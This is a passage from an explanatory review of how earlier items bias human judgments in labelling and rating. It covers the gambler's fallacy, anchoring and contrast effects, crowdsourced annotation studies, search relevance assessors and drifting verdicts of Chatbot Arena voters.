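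Jones, Love and Maddox found repulsion in a classification task too. They showed 20 students 500 rectangles of ten different heights and asked which of two categories each belonged to. Taller rectangles usually belonged to one category, but any height could turn up in either, and the students learned the right answer each time. The researchers could therefore compare trials with the same previous rectangle but different previous labels, which most tasks don't permit, as well as trials with the same previous label but different previous rectangles.

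The previous rectangle's height and its label both affected the current judgment. In the fitted model, each extra step in the previous rectangle's height made the current one seem 0.17 of a step shorter, and the shift was in this direction for 18 of the 20 students. But responses shifted towards the previous label, most strongly when the two rectangles were alike. An earlier case can therefore push the next judgment in opposite directions through its content and its label.

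### Expecting labels to alternate

The gambler's fallacy is the belief that chance corrects itself, so that black is due after a run of red on a roulette wheel. Tversky and Kahneman traced it to an expectation that even a short random series should look representative. A grader with this expectation would be inclined, before judging the next item, to give it a different label from the last one.

Rabin (2000), in *Inference by Believers in the Law of Small Numbers*, modelled people who expect a short series to match the long-run rate too closely. In the urn version of this model, they picture a small urn from which nobody puts the balls back, and they picture a fresh urn every few draws. If the imagined urn holds N items, a share p of them harmful, the expected chance of a harmful item after one harmful draw is:

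(pN − 1) / (N − 1)

Suppose a rater judges independent cases, half of them harmful, as if they were drawn without replacement from a set of ten. After one harmful case, the rater would put the chance that the next is harmful at 4/9, or 44%. After two harmful cases, the estimate would fall to 3/8, or 38%. The true chance stays at 50% because the cases are independent.

In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) looked for the fallacy in decisions by American asylum judges, Indian loan officers in a field experiment, and baseball umpires. Judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant if they had approved the one before. Umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike after calling one, comparing pitches in the same location, and the effect more than doubled for pitches near the edge of the strike zone. Among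 loan officers with moderate approval rates and no reward for accuracy, the tendency to alternate reversed up to 9% of decisions, but stronger incentives reduced this effect.

In an earlier draft, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2014) convert a shift in probability into a share of changed decisions. That share is 2bp(1 − p), where b is the size of the gap between the chance of a "yes" after a "yes" and after a "no", and p is the overall share of "yes" decisions. A gap of 10 percentage points would change 5% of decisions when half of all items get a "yes", and 1.8% when a tenth do.

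The draft also explains why an earlier case has less effect when the evidence is clear. A decision combines the expectation with what the case itself shows. For the grader whose expectation of "harmful" has fallen from 50% to 44% (odds of about 0.8 to 1), an evenly balanced text leaves the final probability at 44%. If the text favours "harmful" by 20 to 1, the final odds are 16 to 1, which is a probability of 94% instead of the 95% it would have been without the drop.

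A contrast effect, in which the previous case shifts the standard for the next, could produce the same alternation. After a strong case, someone who commits the gambler's fallacy expects a weaker one before seeing it, whereas someone subject to contrast finds the next case weaker on seeing it. The decisions alone don't show which happened, so Chen, Moskowitz and Shue tested whether the strength of the previous case mattered after accounting for the decision on it. Under contrast, an outstanding application should hurt the next applicant more than one that barely passed. They found no such difference among judges or loan officers, which favours the gambler's fallacy, but imperfect measures of case strength could have hidden a difference.

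Older items contribute as well. Rabin and Vayanos (2010), in *The Gambler's and Hot-Hand Fallacies*, write the expected reversal as a sum over past results, in which each step back counts for less:

expected luck(t) = −g × [luck(t − 1) + d × luck(t − 2) + d² × luck(t − 3) + …]

Here g is the strength of the fallacy, d is a fraction below 1, and "luck" is the part of each result due to chance. In an experiment where people made up sequences of coin flips, changing the latest flip from heads to tails raised the probability that they chose heads next by an estimated 19.8 percentage points. The same change raised it by 12.2 points when made to the flip before that, and by 9.0 points when made to the flip before that one.

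A long run of similar cases can reverse the expectation that the next one will be different. A person who believes that luck evens out finds a long streak hard to explain by luck, and may conclude that something has changed. A grader might expect a harmless text after two harmful ones, but after ten they might decide that the whole batch is harmful.

### When recent cases carry information

That grader could be right. In an example from Jones and Sieck, a doctor in flu season has good reason to suspect flu in the next patient, because patients who fall ill at the same time often have the same disease. Harmful texts may cluster in the same way if a company sends graders one user's messages together, or everything an automatic filter flagged that day.

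Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence with prior expectations, gives the right amount of influence. In terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, the rule is a sum:

log-odds(harmful) = F(item) + G(previous label)

F is the evidence in the item, and G is the evidence the previous label gives about the next one. If the evidence in an item is 3 to 1 against harm, and the queue is well shuffled with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, G is zero and the probability of harm is 25%. In a queue where 70% of items match the one before, a previous harmful item gives prior odds of 7 to 3 in favor of harm. Combined with the evidence in the item, the odds become 7 to 9, a 44% probability of harm. A grader who ignored the previous item in that queue would be ignoring relevant information.

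People do adjust to such patterns. In Jones and Sieck's first experiment, some students saw a sequence in which 70% of patients had the same disease as the previous patient, and others saw one in which only 30% did. Compared with students who saw a random order, the first group came to rely more on the previous diagnosis and the second group less. But the adjustment was crude. When the next disease tended to match the last patient's but differ from the one before that, students behaved much as they did with a random order. They seemed to track which disease had been common lately, not which of the last two patients had it.

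Similarity to the previous patient should have made no difference in these sequences, because that patient's symptoms added no information beyond the patient's disease, but students relied on it anyway. Jones and Sieck suggest that this habit makes sense when the signs of a disease change over time, since a recent patient is then a better guide to what the symptoms mean. The same could apply to a grader when a slang term acquires a new meaning. Relying on similar examples is also not irrational in itself. *Relation between the Rational Model and the Context Model of Categorization* (1991) proves that Medin and Schaffer's model is a special case of John Anderson's rational model.

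In a shuffled queue, a new grader can still learn from earlier items how common harm is. If eight of the first ten texts were harmful, the grader can reasonably expect more harmful texts. But each of the ten is equally informative, so the latest deserves no extra weight, and after several thousand items, one more should barely change the grader's estimate. Graders who never learn the correct labels have only their own labels to learn from, so mistakenly labeling one item "harmful" can lead them to expect harm in the next.

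A grader who marks a borderline text harmful because neighbouring texts were harmful may be right more often in that queue, but the label then reflects information that is not in the text. Someone training a model to judge texts one at a time would prefer labels based on each text alone, even if the grader's inference was justified.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

Averages are a poor guide to whether earlier cases are affecting judgments. In the rectangle experiment, students repeated the previous correct category on 53.9% of trials, close to the 50% expected by chance. Yet for some pairs of rectangles, changing the previous label changed the response rate by as much as 54 percentage points. Students tended strongly to repeat the previous category when the two rectangles were similar, but averaging these trials with those where the rectangles were dissimilar mostly hid the effect.

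The same can happen in a grading queue. If one item in ten follows a harmful look-alike that raises the chance of "harmful" by 14 points, and the other nine each follow an item that lowers it by 1.6 points, the average shift is about zero. Effects can also cancel within a single judgment. The harmful look-alike in the earlier example raised the odds of "harmful" from even to 1.8 to 1. If its severity also moved the reference enough to divide the odds by 1.8, the probability would return to 0.50 and the grader would appear unaffected.

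Pooling different graders creates the opposite problem, an apparent effect where none exists. If a strict grader labels 80% of items harmful, a lenient one labels 20% harmful, and neither is influenced by earlier items, then in their combined records "harmful" follows "harmful" 68% of the time and follows "harmless" only 32% of the time, because most of the harmful labels come from the strict grader. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue warn about this in their draft, and add that subtracting each person's own average creates a false alternation when the series is short.

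Researchers can test which mechanism is responsible by showing the same item after different predecessors and varying the predecessor's resemblance, severity and label separately. Raising the predecessor's severity while keeping its label the same should lower the next rating if the rater's reference point shifts, but make no difference if the rater simply anchors on the last score. Changing its label from "harmless" to "harmful" should make a "harmful" label more likely for a similar item under exemplar retrieval, and less likely under the gambler's fallacy. Similarity alone can't distinguish these last two explanations, because the alternation among Chen's judges was also stronger when successive cases shared characteristics.

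Comparisons between two answers can also help separate the mechanisms. A moving reference should not affect them, because it drops out of the difference in quality: (qA − r) − (qB − r) = qA − qB. Exemplar retrieval can still affect the choice if an earlier bad answer resembles only one of the two. Anchoring can pull a rating towards the last point used on a preference scale, and a rater who has chosen the left-hand answer four times may feel that the right-hand one is due. These predictions follow from the formulas, but the experiments on diseases, rectangles and tones can't confirm them because they all used single items.

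| Mechanism | Direction of the shift | Dependence on similarity | Speed of decay | Are relative judgments spared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplar retrieval | Towards the label of the earlier case | Strong | Depends on how fast the memory fades; can be slow | No, if the earlier case resembles only one answer |
| Anchoring on the last score | Towards the previous score | None in the simple formula | Very fast; mostly gone after one or two items | No, if raters use a graded preference scale |
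| Moving reference | Away from the severity or quality of recent items | None in the simple formula | Gradual; half gone after about three items if k = 0.2 | Yes, if both answers share one reference |
| Gambler's fallacy | Away from the previous label; may reverse after a long run | None in the formula, but stronger between similar asylum cases | Gradual; still present three coin flips back | No, if raters expect the winning side to alternate |

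## The effect of the previous item in text labelling

If a labelling project records the order in which each person saw the texts, researchers can test whether the previous item influences the next label without running a new experiment. They check whether a person's last label helps predict the next one after accounting for the next text's correct label. Most of the evidence comes from routine jobs in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another, how good a translation is, or how well a web page answers a search query.

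### The standard test and its pitfalls

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, use a regression, a formula whose coefficients a program chooses to fit the recorded labels as closely as possible:

Y(t) = b0 + b1 × Y(t − 1) + b2 × Gold(t) + error

Y(t) is the label a rater gives to item t, Y(t − 1) is the label the same rater gave to the item before it, and Gold(t) is the correct label for item t, usually an expert's. If raters respond only to the current item, b1 is zero. A positive b1 means that labels shift towards the previous one (assimilation), and a negative b1 means that they shift away from it, because of contrast or the gambler's fallacy. With b1 = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 100, a rater would score the same item five points higher after giving the previous item 80 than after giving it 30.

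For yes-or-no labels, the formula predicts the log-odds of "yes" instead. A b1 of −0.2 then multiplies the odds by exp(−0.2), about 0.82. If the chance of "yes" is 50% after a "no", it is 45% after a "yes".

Good texts usually get high scores, so Y(t − 1) reflects both the previous item's content and its label. The coefficient b1 therefore measures their net effect. If the two effects are opposite, like those in the rectangle experiment, they may cancel out and leave b1 near zero.

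Pooling strict and lenient raters also biases b1. Comparing each label with the rater's own average adjusts for differences in strictness, but in short batches it biases b1 in the opposite direction.

Holding a rater's total number of "true" labels fixed can make each label seem to depend on the previous one even when it doesn't. Suppose a rater labels five of ten items "true", and no item influences the next. If one label is "true", four of the other nine are "true" (44%), but if it is "false", five of the other nine are (56%). "True" therefore seems 11 percentage points less likely after a "true" than after a "false". Subtracting the average of n independent labels from each label gives them an expected correlation of −1/(n − 1), which is −0.11 for 10 labels, −0.05 for 20 and −0.01 for 100. A batch that always contains the same number of "true" items can produce a similar error if the gold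 labels don't fully capture what the raters respond to.

### Yes-or-no labels that alternate

Mathur and colleagues applied the test to two sets of yes-or-no labels from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In the textual entailment task, workers read two texts and judged whether the second followed from the first. In the other, they judged which of two events happened first. Entailment items came in batches of 20 and event items in batches of 10. Ten workers labelled each batch.

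Among workers who agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time, b1 was −0.169 for entailment and −0.567 for event order. If the chance of a "true" label is 50% after a "false", it falls to 46% for entailment and 36% for event order after a "true". This would change roughly 2% of entailment labels and 7% of event labels, according to the formula for changed decisions in the previous section.

These gaps of 4 and 14 points are close to the 5 and 11 points that the averaging error alone could produce in batches of 20 and 10. Mathur and colleagues controlled for each worker's share of "true" labels and left the current label out of that share. This should prevent the error, because in a random order the previous label is then no more informative about the current one than any other label in the average. The similarity may be a coincidence, but a repeat with longer batches would be more convincing.

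A second concern is that everyone who labelled a batch saw it in the same order. If most of the ten workers misread two neighbouring items in opposite directions, their labels will seem to alternate because of the order, even though the items themselves are the cause. The expert labels can't correct for this, because the experts read the items properly. Ten workers who share one order therefore provide less evidence than ten who each see a different order.

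The paper is also inconsistent about the event task. According to the text, the coefficient for all workers combined was small and negative in both tasks, but the table lists +0.198 for event order. A positive value is plausible because that group included people who gave every item in a batch the same label, which pushes the coefficient up. After Mathur and colleagues removed those people, the coefficient was −0.511. The discrepancy does not affect the result for the better workers.

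### Translation scores that follow the last one

For machine translation, the effect of the previous item had the opposite sign. Workers moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how much of a reference translation's meaning the machine's version kept. At least 15 workers scored each batch of 100 items. Some items were repeats, some human translations and some deliberately damaged, which let the organisers identify careless workers and reject their scores. Mathur and colleagues converted each worker's scores to standard deviations from that worker's mean, and used the average of at least 15 good workers in place of an expert's score.

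For good workers, the coefficient for the previous score (b1) was 0.030, so a previous score one standard deviation higher raised the next by 0.03 standard deviations. If a worker's scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is less than one point on the slider. For rejected workers, b1 was 0.192, and the coefficient for the translation's own quality was 0.256, compared with 0.741 for good workers. The previous score therefore counted three quarters as much as the translation's quality for rejected workers, but only 4% as much for good ones. With 100 items in a batch, the averaging error is about −0.01, so it can't explain a positive b1.

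The effect shrank as good workers went through a batch:

| Part of the batch | Good workers | Moderate workers | Rejected workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.044 | 0.063 | 0.179 |
| Middle third | 0.032 | 0.034 | 0.173 |
| Last third | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.225 |

Mathur and colleagues suggest that the workers were still learning to use the scale at the start. The workers had no instructions beyond the slider and its three marks, so the previous score may have been one of the few guides they had. That would also explain why the rejected workers didn't improve, if they made little effort to learn the scale.

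The figure is larger in a simpler comparison, in which translations that followed a high-scoring one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-scoring one. The regression probably understates the effect because it estimates the correct score by averaging scores from people who had all just seen the same previous translation. If that translation raised everyone's score, it also raised the average, and the increase was attributed to the quality of the translation being scored.

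The shared order also explains why using more workers didn't solve the problem. When Mathur and colleagues averaged the scores of 15 workers, a gap of 0.12 remained. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but here a translation that followed a bad one did so for every worker.

The harm depends on what people use the scores for. A comparison of whole translation systems averages over many sentences in random order, so the effect should even out. An organiser could still lower one system's result by always showing its output after bad translations. Scores for single sentences stay biased even in random order, which is a problem for anyone who trains an automatic scorer on them.

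The previous item had almost no effect in a third kind of data, news headlines that workers rated for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were. b1 was −0.01 and not significant among workers whose ratings tracked the experts' well, and −0.04 among the rest. Six other ratings came between one anger rating and the next, which may have weakened any effect. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* cites Mathur and colleagues for order effects in ratings of emotional intensity, although they found the smallest effect in this task.

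### One document or twenty

Search companies pay people to label how relevant a page is to a query, and studies of these labels disagree about the direction of the effect. In *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration*, Scholer, Kelly and colleagues (2013) found a contrast effect, in which judges gave higher labels after seeing worse documents. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) describe the experiment in *The Crowd is Made of People*. Each judge first saw 20 documents of high, medium or low quality, and then 28 more. Judges who started with low-quality documents labelled the later ones about 0.3 points higher on a four-point scale than judges who started with high-quality documents. The researchers call this "threshold priming" because the first documents seem to set the standard for the rest. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues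 (2024) report that language models grading documents in batches mostly show the same pattern, though one model reversed it in the longest batches.

A single earlier document mostly caused assimilation, meaning that assessors labelled the next document more like it. Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz (2015), in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation*, took 400 queries from Microsoft's search engine Bing and hired 220 assessors in three groups. One group labelled a target document for each query as Bad, Good or Perfect without seeing another document first. The other two groups labelled the same target immediately after an earlier document, which differed between the groups. Assessors who had just labelled a document Good or Perfect gave the target that same label more often than the first group did, but those who had just labelled one Bad were less likely to choose Bad again.

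All three differences are significant, though less strongly than the paper reports. Its p-values for Bad and Perfect are 0.0028 and 0.0093, but a test with two degrees of freedom would give about 0.012 and 0.034. The same three assessors also labelled both the earlier document and the target, so a generous trio would tend to call both Good even if neither label influenced the other. Such generosity can't explain the result after Bad documents, where the labels moved apart.

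Shokouhi and colleagues argue that their findings are compatible with Scholer's. One document may suggest what the next one will be like, but it hardly changes what a judge expects from a whole set, whereas twenty documents do. In the moving-reference formula from the previous section, with k = 0.05, one document likewise moves the reference only 5% of the way towards its own quality, while 20 equally good documents move it 64% of the way.

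Thomas and colleagues analysed a much larger set of data, more than 300,000 labels from almost 600 judges doing routine work at Bing. When a session began with "perfect", later labels were 47% more likely than usual to be "perfect". When it began with "bad", later labels were 9% more likely to be "bad". Only "fair", a little-used label for middling pages, became less common after appearing first.

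Those percentages probably reflect both influence and differences between judges, since a generous judge is more likely both to begin with "perfect" and to use it again. Bing's judges differ a lot, with a gap of 13 points out of 100 between the 25th and 75th percentiles in one of the models. The way the match with the first label faded is better evidence of influence, because a judge's lasting generosity wouldn't disappear over so few items. The second label was the most likely to match, then the third, and so on until the match rate fell to chance some time after the tenth.

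Thomas and colleagues also cite Carterette and Soboroff's study of official test collections, in which assessors who had just labelled a document relevant were 22% more likely, in relative terms, to label the next one relevant. If 20% of documents were normally labelled relevant, the figure after a relevant document would be about 24%. But Shokouhi and colleagues point out that the study had no labels from people who hadn't seen the previous document, so some of the repetition may have occurred because the documents really were alike.

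None of these experiments varied how closely one text resembled the last, so they measured order effects without isolating exemplar effects. The Bing records come closest to isolating them. Judges gave pages about half a point more, out of 100, for each earlier page they had seen from the same website. Pages from a site came up in roughly random order, so there is little reason to think the later ones were better. The effect depends on a surface feature the pages share, but it may come from familiarity with the site rather than memory of a particular page or label.

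Scores at Bing also changed with the time of day. Judges scored pages up to 3.8 points below average late at night and up to 2.7 points above average during the day. Their scores also rose by about a point per hour of work, while they varied their scores less and spent less time on each. Thomas and colleagues attribute this threshold drift mainly to fatigue. In a regression on the previous label, a slow change like this could look like assimilation, because neighbouring labels come from the same hour and the same stage of a session.

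### Opening reviews and runs of similar texts

The largest study on the order of texts is Toker, Sarne and Schler's *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process*. In 17 experiments, most of which used food reviews, 1,640 people scored customer reviews from 1 (strongly negative) to 5 (strongly positive) and couldn't go back to change a score. Toker and colleagues treated the average score from a large group who saw the reviews in random order as the correct answer.

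Some people began with the three most positive reviews and others with the two most negative. Those who began with positive reviews gave lower scores overall, and those who began with negative reviews gave higher ones, as expected from a contrast effect. Average scores were almost identical on two marketplaces, Mechanical Turk and Prolific, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one pool of workers.

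However, the opening reviews came from the same set of 20 as the rest. If the averages leave them out, that alone would account for some of the difference. Removing three reviews that score 4.8 from a set that averages 3.0 leaves 17 that average about 2.7, even if nobody's standard has changed. Error sizes avoid this problem because they compare each review with its own correct score. They differed significantly between openings, but not simply according to how extreme the opening was, since some random openings led to larger errors than the all-positive or all-negative ones.

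When people saw the reviews in random order, their errors were 19% larger in the first five reviews than in the last five, and were still falling after 15 reviews. Similarly, the previous item affected the translation workers most near the start. Both groups may have needed to see a range of items before they could use the scale consistently.

The Estonian annotator who noticed contrast in their own scoring had just rescored 250 texts four months after first scoring them. They felt they had started, perhaps subconsciously, to look for signs of objectivity. So the change may have begun with what they noticed in the text, before any change in the standard they applied.

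That second round also shows how unstable such scores can be. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* reports correlations of only 0.58 for one annotator and 0.42 for the other between their own first and second scores. Most of these texts were in the second round because the annotators had disagreed about them, so they were unusually hard to score. Both annotators recognised some texts but didn't remember their earlier scores. A different order may explain part of the change, but so may the passage of time. One annotator thought working from home could also have mattered.

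The previous item can help when it comes from the same speaker, because a person's earlier sentences are evidence about their mood. Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues (2019), in *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering on Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations*, had workers rate the emotion in short clips of people talking. Some workers heard the clips from a monologue in their original order, and others heard clips from all speakers shuffled together. The ordered clips got slightly more positive ratings, by about 0.1 points, and these ratings were closer to what the speakers had reported feeling. But workers who heard the clips in order agreed with each other less.

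Across these studies, a single previous item usually pulls the next graded score towards its own, while a run of similar items pushes later scores away. In the yes-or-no tasks, however, one previous label was enough to push the next one away. People may expect two labels to alternate more readily than they expect a low score to follow a 70. None of these studies gave the same people both kinds of scale, so the difference could also come from the texts, the batch lengths or the workers.

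### Decisions with higher stakes

The asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires in the previous section also made yes-or-no decisions and alternated too much. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue found that the judges' shift of up to 3.3 percentage points after one approval grew to 5.5 points after two in a row. The gap of about 4 points in the entailment labels is therefore not unusual, even for trained professionals deciding asylum cases. Big Think quotes the researchers' estimate that the error affects "up to two percent" of asylum decisions, about the same share as for entailment.

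The conditions that made the effect stronger are common in online labelling. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue found more alternation when decision-makers were less experienced, cases came close together in time and incentives to be accurate were weaker. A new crowd worker with a fixed payment per item meets all three conditions, whereas an experienced safety grader who has to pass regular audits may meet only one. Unlike text labels, most asylum applications have no expert answer to compare decisions with, so the researchers had to rely on the near-random order of cases to argue that the alternation was a mistake.

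The table reports each result in its own units. A change in odds, a fraction of a standard deviation and a share of reversed decisions measure different things, so comparing the numbers doesn't show which task is most affected.

| Task and source | What came before | Size of the effect | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual entailment, good workers (Mathur and colleagues) | A "true" label | Odds of "true" multiplied by 0.84 | Away |
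| Event order, good workers (Mathur and colleagues) | A "true" label | Odds of "true" multiplied by 0.57 | Away |
| Headline emotions, good workers (Mathur and colleagues) | A score one point higher | −0.01 points, not significant | None clear |
| Translation quality (Mathur and colleagues) | A score one standard deviation higher | 0.030 standard deviations for good workers, 0.192 for rejected ones | Towards |
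| Translation quality (Mathur and colleagues) | A high-scoring rather than a low-scoring translation | 0.18 standard deviations; 0.12 after averaging 15 workers | Towards |
| Search relevance (Scholer and colleagues) | 20 good rather than 20 poor documents | About 0.3 points on a four-point scale | Away |
| Search relevance (Thomas and colleagues) | "Perfect" as the first label of a session | "Perfect" 47% more common later, partly because judges differ | Towards |
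| Review sentiment (Toker and colleagues) | Fewer reviews already scored | Errors 19% larger in the first five reviews than in the last five | Not a directional measure |
| Subjectivity (*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*) | Several subjective texts in a row | One annotator's impression, with no measured size | Away |
| Asylum decisions (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue) | One approval | Up to 3.3 percentage points | Away |
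| Loan decisions (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue) | The previous decision | Up to 9% of decisions reversed, among moderate officers with no reward for accuracy | Away |
| Called strikes in baseball (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue) | A called strike | 1.5 percentage points | Away |

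## Raters who compare chatbot answers

Most of the raters described so far labeled or scored one item at a time. People who supply preference data for chatbots usually choose between two answers, and that choice should depend less on a remembered standard. In the largest test of this idea, Chen and colleagues used the public log of votes from the website Chatbot Arena to find out whether people judged the same models differently over the months, and whether a voter's last comparison affected the next one.

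### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Companies sometimes change the model behind a product name, so a fall in a chatbot's ratings may mean that the chatbot itself got worse. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only models with fixed versions. These were either dated versions that a company offers as permanent, such as gpt-4-0613, or models with published weights. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models between May 2023 and August 2024. The votes were blind, because the site shows the models' names only after a vote.

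The main regression compares each pair of models only with itself:

both bad = a(pair) + b × months + error

"Both bad" is 1 if the voter rejected both answers and 0 otherwise. Each pair of models has its own constant, a(pair), which accounts for how good those two models are, so only changes within a pair can affect b. If voters rejected both answers from the same two models 15% of the time one month and 17% the next, the estimate of b from that pair alone would be 2 percentage points.

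The share of "both are bad" votes rose by an estimated 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), against an average of 17.1%. Chen and colleagues also checked the trend without a regression, using 14 pairs of chatbots that people had judged often in both 2023 and 2024. The share rose in all 14 pairs, and overall it went from 15.5% to 23.3%. Few pairs stayed on the site for long, so the trend comes mostly from short, overlapping periods. Among the pairs that people judged over at least six months, the share rose more slowly, by 1.10 points a month.

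If voters' standards for an acceptable answer rose, they should have rejected both answers in some cases where they would earlier have picked a winner. Consistent with this, the share of votes that picked a winner fell by 1.62 percentage points a month, while ties hardly changed.

When voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about two thirds of the time. In 2024 the trend in that share was 0.00 points a month (standard error 0.13). Over the 7.4 months of 2024 in the log, the 95% interval for the total change was −1.9 to 1.9 points, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The share was less steady in 2023, when there were few votes and a small set of early models. It once fell to 9.4 points below its May 2023 level, then stayed 4 to 6 points below that level from December onwards. The evidence for stable choices therefore comes from 2024.

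Even for 2024, the flat share is harder to interpret than it looks. When thresholds rise, the choices that disappear are between two poor answers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger model's share stays the same only if it was winning those choices at its usual rate. If voters had instead been picking at random, removing 14 such votes from every 70 would raise the stronger model's share from 66.5% to about 70.6%, so a flat share could hide a four-point decline in how well people chose.

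A flat trend also doesn't rule out a constant order effect. If the previous comparison had reversed 5% of choices throughout 2024, the stronger model's share would have been about 1.7 points lower every month, and the trend would still have been flat.

### Pickier voters or harder questions

A rise in rejections could mean that voters raised their thresholds, or that they read more closely and noticed more faults. Chen and colleagues call either change "pickier" because nobody can tell from a vote which one occurred. Rejections could also have risen because the answers got worse, most obviously if visitors, who write their own prompts, asked harder questions.

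The trend survived every check on these other explanations, though its size varied:

| Votes or adjustment | Rise in "both are bad", points a month |
|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for prompt language, content, difficulty and length | 1.57 |
| Easy English prompts with a single exchange | 1.30 |
| Models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
| Within periods between any changes to the voting page | 1.03 |
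| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Same voter judging the same pair more than a month apart | 2.30 |
| First recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

Harder prompts remain the most plausible alternative explanation for the trend, because the log has no prompt text and only coarse difficulty tags. The recorded features of prompts and conversations explain only about 2% of the variation in votes within pairs. Chen and colleagues calculate that selection on unrecorded features would have to be 36 times as strong as selection on recorded ones to remove the trend. That figure assumes that a complete description of the prompts would explain little more of the variation than the recorded features do. If a complete description could explain 10%, the figure falls to about 3.

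Because the rise occurs within the same voter, a change in who votes can't be the only cause. Harder questions could still explain it, since people may set more demanding tasks as they learn what chatbots can do.

People who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote, before they had any recorded comparisons behind them, which limits how much of the drift earlier cases on the site can explain. These newcomers may have brought higher standards from other chatbots, or the site may have begun to attract choosier people. Chen and colleagues favour the first explanation, in line with adaptation-level theory, which would mean the drift comes from months of experience with improving chatbots rather than from the last few answers a person read.

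More experienced voters on the site also gave harsher verdicts. Within the same calendar month, votes from people with at least ten earlier votes were 2.56 points more likely to be "both are bad". However, this comparison is between different people, and frequent voters may have been harder to please from the start.

### The effect of the previous comparison

Chatbot Arena chooses which models a voter sees, so the strength of the models in the voter's previous comparison depends largely on chance. Chen and colleagues used this to test 916,214 votes for a contrast effect, in which a strong answer makes the next ones look worse. If the effect exists, voters should reject both answers more often after a comparison that included a strong model.

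They measured strength on the Elo scale, where a model rated 100 points above another is expected to score about 64% against it, counting a tie as half a win. For every additional 100 points in the rating of the better model in the previous comparison, the chance of a "both are bad" vote changed by −0.11 percentage points (standard error 0.09, 95% interval about −0.29 to 0.07). Even at the upper end of that interval, a previous model 400 points stronger would raise the rate of "both are bad" votes by less than 0.3 percentage points.

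Comparing each voter only with themselves gave an effect of −0.25 points (standard error 0.09). Voters were therefore slightly more lenient after seeing a strong model, which is the opposite of a contrast effect.

This result also limits how quickly a voter's reference could move. In months when the average model on the site was 100 points stronger, rejections of the same pairs were 7.32 points more common. If the whole difference came from a reference that follows recent quality, as in the moving-reference formula, the previous comparison would move the reference by at most 0.07/7.32, or about 1%, of the way towards that comparison's quality. The earlier examples used 5% and 20%. At 1%, one comparison hardly matters, but its influence takes about 70 comparisons to halve. The calculation is rough, because model quality rose almost in step with the calendar and voters also use chatbots elsewhere.

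The null result is good evidence against a large, general contrast effect among visitors to the site, but weaker evidence against the other ways an earlier case could affect a later judgment.

A strong previous model can affect the next verdict in two opposite ways. Its good answer may make the next answers look worse, but the voter is also more likely to have just accepted an answer, and people sometimes repeat their last verdict. The rectangle experiment found opposing effects of this kind from an item's content and its label. Chen and colleagues' regression includes the previous models' strength but not the previous vote, so it measures only the net effect. A slight tendency to repeat the last verdict would explain why voters were more lenient after strong models.

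The test also ignores how similar each pair is to the one before it. A visitor who has just caught an invented citation may distrust a genuine one in the next pair, but a birthday poem wouldn't resemble the earlier case. The log doesn't include the text, so it can't be used to tell these situations apart, and averaging over both would greatly dilute an exemplar effect that occurs only in the first.

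The regression also ignores the time between a rater's recorded votes, which could be a minute or a month. In the study of childbirth, the effect of the last delivery disappeared after 72 hours. The Arena log has timestamps, so researchers could repeat the test on votes cast within a few minutes of each other.

The test measured whether voters rejected both answers, not which answer they chose. It could therefore miss voters who come to favour whichever side has not won lately, or who penalise an answer for a fault seen in the previous pair. These errors would matter most for a dataset of choices between A and B.

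Arena visitors also work differently from paid raters. They judge answers to their own questions and stop when they like, and the log averages fewer than four votes per voter identifier. A paid rater may judge dozens of answers in a row to questions that other people wrote. Visitors who vote only a few times must rarely see the long runs of similar items that shifted search assessors' standards.

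Finally, the votes are noisy. People who share a network address may share an identifier, so the "previous" comparison sometimes belonged to someone else. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) suggests that some visitors vote carelessly because they have no incentive to do otherwise, and notes that such votes are hard to tell from honest votes on two similar answers. Random votes don't depend on earlier comparisons, so if a fifth of votes were random, an effect of 0.10 points among the rest would appear as 0.08. Noise could therefore shrink an effect but would not hide a large one.

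### Correcting the drift with other models' votes

If voters become harsher towards all models at the same rate, votes on some models can be used to correct the verdicts on others. Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 unchanged models, each with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. To correct the verdicts on gpt-4-0613, for example, they used the pairs without it to estimate how much more often voters said "both are bad" in each month than at the start. They then subtracted that increase from gpt-4-0613's "both are bad" rate for the same month. If the rate had risen by 6 points for the other pairs and 7 points for gpt-4-0613, the corrected rise would be 1 point.

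Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models showed a significant rise in rejections, and the average trend was 1.40 points a month. Someone watching any of those 17 would have concluded that the model was getting worse. The correction cut the average trend by 86%, to 0.19 points a month. Three models still showed a significant rise, and one showed a significant fall.

The test works because the drift affected all the models, but it can't identify the cause. If every visitor had begun to ask harder questions, rejections would also have risen for all models, and the correction would have removed that rise too. The correction would not remove an exemplar effect, which depends on the particular case a person has just seen and so doesn't shift a whole month's votes together. A company that uses reference items to correct a moving standard would still need another way to find cases that misleadingly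 resemble one a rater has just seen.

### Choices that people do not repeat

An earlier case is more likely to change a rater's judgment if the rater has no firm opinion. Asking people to judge the same thing twice is one way to find out how firm their opinions are.

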